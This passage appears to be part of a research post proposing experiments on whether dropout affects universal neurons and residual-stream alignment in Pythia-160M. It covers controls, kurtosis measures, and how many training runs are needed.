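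Near-duplicate neurons could inflate the count of universal neurons. If dropout produced ten copies of one neuron and the dropout model served as the reference, all ten might count as universal, although they represent only one feature. Keeping a standard model as the reference reduces this problem. Grouping neurons with nearly identical activations and counting each group once would also help.

The attention variant is a useful control because dropout on attention weights favours neither MLP neurons nor residual coordinates. An effect that appears in both variants probably doesn't come from dropout favouring particular axes. An effect that appears only in the "alldropout" model would suggest that dropout on the block outputs or embeddings causes it, assuming the two models were otherwise trained the same way.

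#### Other measurements

A second measurement, which needs only the weights, is the excess kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses it to measure how selective a neuron is, and Gurnee and colleagues used a similar measure to find prediction neurons. The paper presents it as a way to compare groups of neurons, not as a definition of having a single meaning. Comparing neurons between two models took about 4 to 192 hours on one A100 GPU, depending on model size, so the test should be feasible for models as small as Pythia-160M.

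For sublayer-output dropout, the residual stream is at least as worth studying as the neurons, because the dropout acts there. The same models could be used to measure residual kurtosis and how much better single coordinates match labelled features than randomly rotated ones do. If dropout has any effect on alignment at the usual low rates, residual coordinates seem most likely to show it.

Comparisons between models trained with and without dropout also need to control for differences in performance. EleutherAI has released 154 checkpoints from the training of the standard Pythia-160M, so a researcher could compare the dropout model with both the finished standard model and the standard checkpoint that has the same loss as the dropout model. Pona used a similar control in the toy experiments.

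#### Additional training runs

The released models include only one run of each dropout variant, which is too few to settle the question. If dropout had no effect, the "alldropout" model would still have a 1 in 10 chance of scoring higher than all nine standard copies. With three dropout runs, the chance that all three would score higher than all nine would be 1 in 220. A single run would be convincing only if the difference were very large.

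A fuller experiment would train at least three copies of the model at each of several dropout rates. The rates should include 0, the usual 0.1 and at least one above 0.5, since the toy models behaved differently at low and high rates. Some runs should apply dropout to the block outputs and others directly to the MLP neurons. Runs at different rates could share initial weights and the order of training data, which would remove two sources of random variation.

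These runs might not need the full 300 billion tokens. Nandan and colleagues found that most universal neurons in GPT-2 small were already present a quarter of the way through training. Residual outliers would probably need longer runs, because Ahmadian and colleagues found many more of them in their fully trained model.
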